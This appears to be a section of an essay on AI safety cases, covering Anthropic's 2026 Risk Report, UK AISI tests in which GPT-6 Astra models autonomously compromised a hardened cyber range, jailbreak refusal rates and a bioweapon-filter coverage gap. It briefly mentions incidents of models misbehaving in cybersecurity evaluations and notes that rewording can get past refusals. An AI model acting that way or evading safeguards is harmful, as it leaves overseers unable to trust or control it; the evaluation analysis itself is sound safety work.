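Anthropic took a precaution of this kind in 2025, according to the news site gentic.news, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it wasn't sure that the model had reached the relevant thresholds. The site argues that gaps in measurement make evaluations more likely to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution.

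### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has since published a much longer argument about models near its thresholds, a second Risk Report of 186 pages covering February to mid-July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, gives ratings for four kinds of risk, none above "low". The risk from automated AI research remained low, but Anthropic was less confident than before. Its best task-based tests were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative.

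The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes Anthropic's definition of the threshold for automated AI research as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company finds its AI research significantly faster with AI assistance, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software.

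The scores here are already high, so for this part of the inability argument Anthropic has to show that a model can do well on the tests without doubling the speed of research. Better prompts can make a low score easier to trust, but they can't show this. The remaining margin is also hard to judge. According to the forum post, the report shows capabilities growing at an increasing rate, so a margin based on past growth could run out sooner than expected.

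Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk shows how a developer can rely less on an uncertain claim that its model lacks a capability. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic calls the judgment about novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

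Anthropic applied safeguards despite that judgement. If someone later finds a prompt that takes the model over the higher threshold, the company will have been wrong about the model's abilities, but some protection will already be in place. That protection may not be enough, since an attacker working on a novel weapon could have more skill and money than the attackers the safeguards were designed to stop.

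In the August report, Anthropic also changed its assessment in response to new evidence, raising its risk rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Outside reviewers can also prompt revisions. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and published both its original review and an updated one. The updated review took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

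### A model that succeeds every time

A safety case needs a different argument once a model demonstrates the capability. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described tests of OpenAI models on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research and has strong security controls. Its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

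The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These successes didn't depend on detailed instructions. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), UK AISI gave the models only the objective. The models devised experiments, built or repaired tools, and developed new techniques. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget of the novice in the cyber template.

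The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78% for this prompt and network. A different phrasing might do worse, but the inability argument would still fail because attackers can use the phrasing that works.

The test could still overstate the danger to real companies. Zorz lists several reasons:

- A router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the external computers.
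- Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack.
- Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

UK AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, but an inability argument has to hold without them. Other limitations make the result an underestimate. UK AISI noted that better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve performance. The result therefore refutes the claim that these models can't compromise a hardened network, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a particular company.

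GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. They show that it was much less capable than the newer models under the same conditions, but it might have got further if a person had guided it or given it a better prompt. Rerunning the test with hints would show how much help it needed.

### From inability to safeguards

OpenAI had begun to prepare for this before UK AISI published its results. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Under this approach, a developer has to take precautions unless it can show that the model lacks the ability.

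The definition limits which prompts count. A model that succeeds only with detailed guidance might not meet the requirement about high-level goals, but it could still help an attacker who can provide that guidance. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a model below this threshold as harmless without testing it with more detailed prompts.

When a developer can no longer claim that a model is incapable, it has to show in the safety case that attackers can't get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and monitors more of their activity. The results of safeguard tests can also depend on wording, because a model that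 refuses one version of a harmful request may answer another.

The developer must also show that the safeguards run wherever people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. A test of the filters themselves would not have revealed this gap.

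Security also matters more. Someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. Theft also ends the evaluators' advantage, which, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, depends on access that attackers lack.

Even then, a safety case still needs some claims of inability. The AI Security Institute notes that an argument based on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. That may be hard to show for a model that can break into a hardened network by itself, and a low score on a test of that ability could again be due to the evaluators not finding the right prompt.
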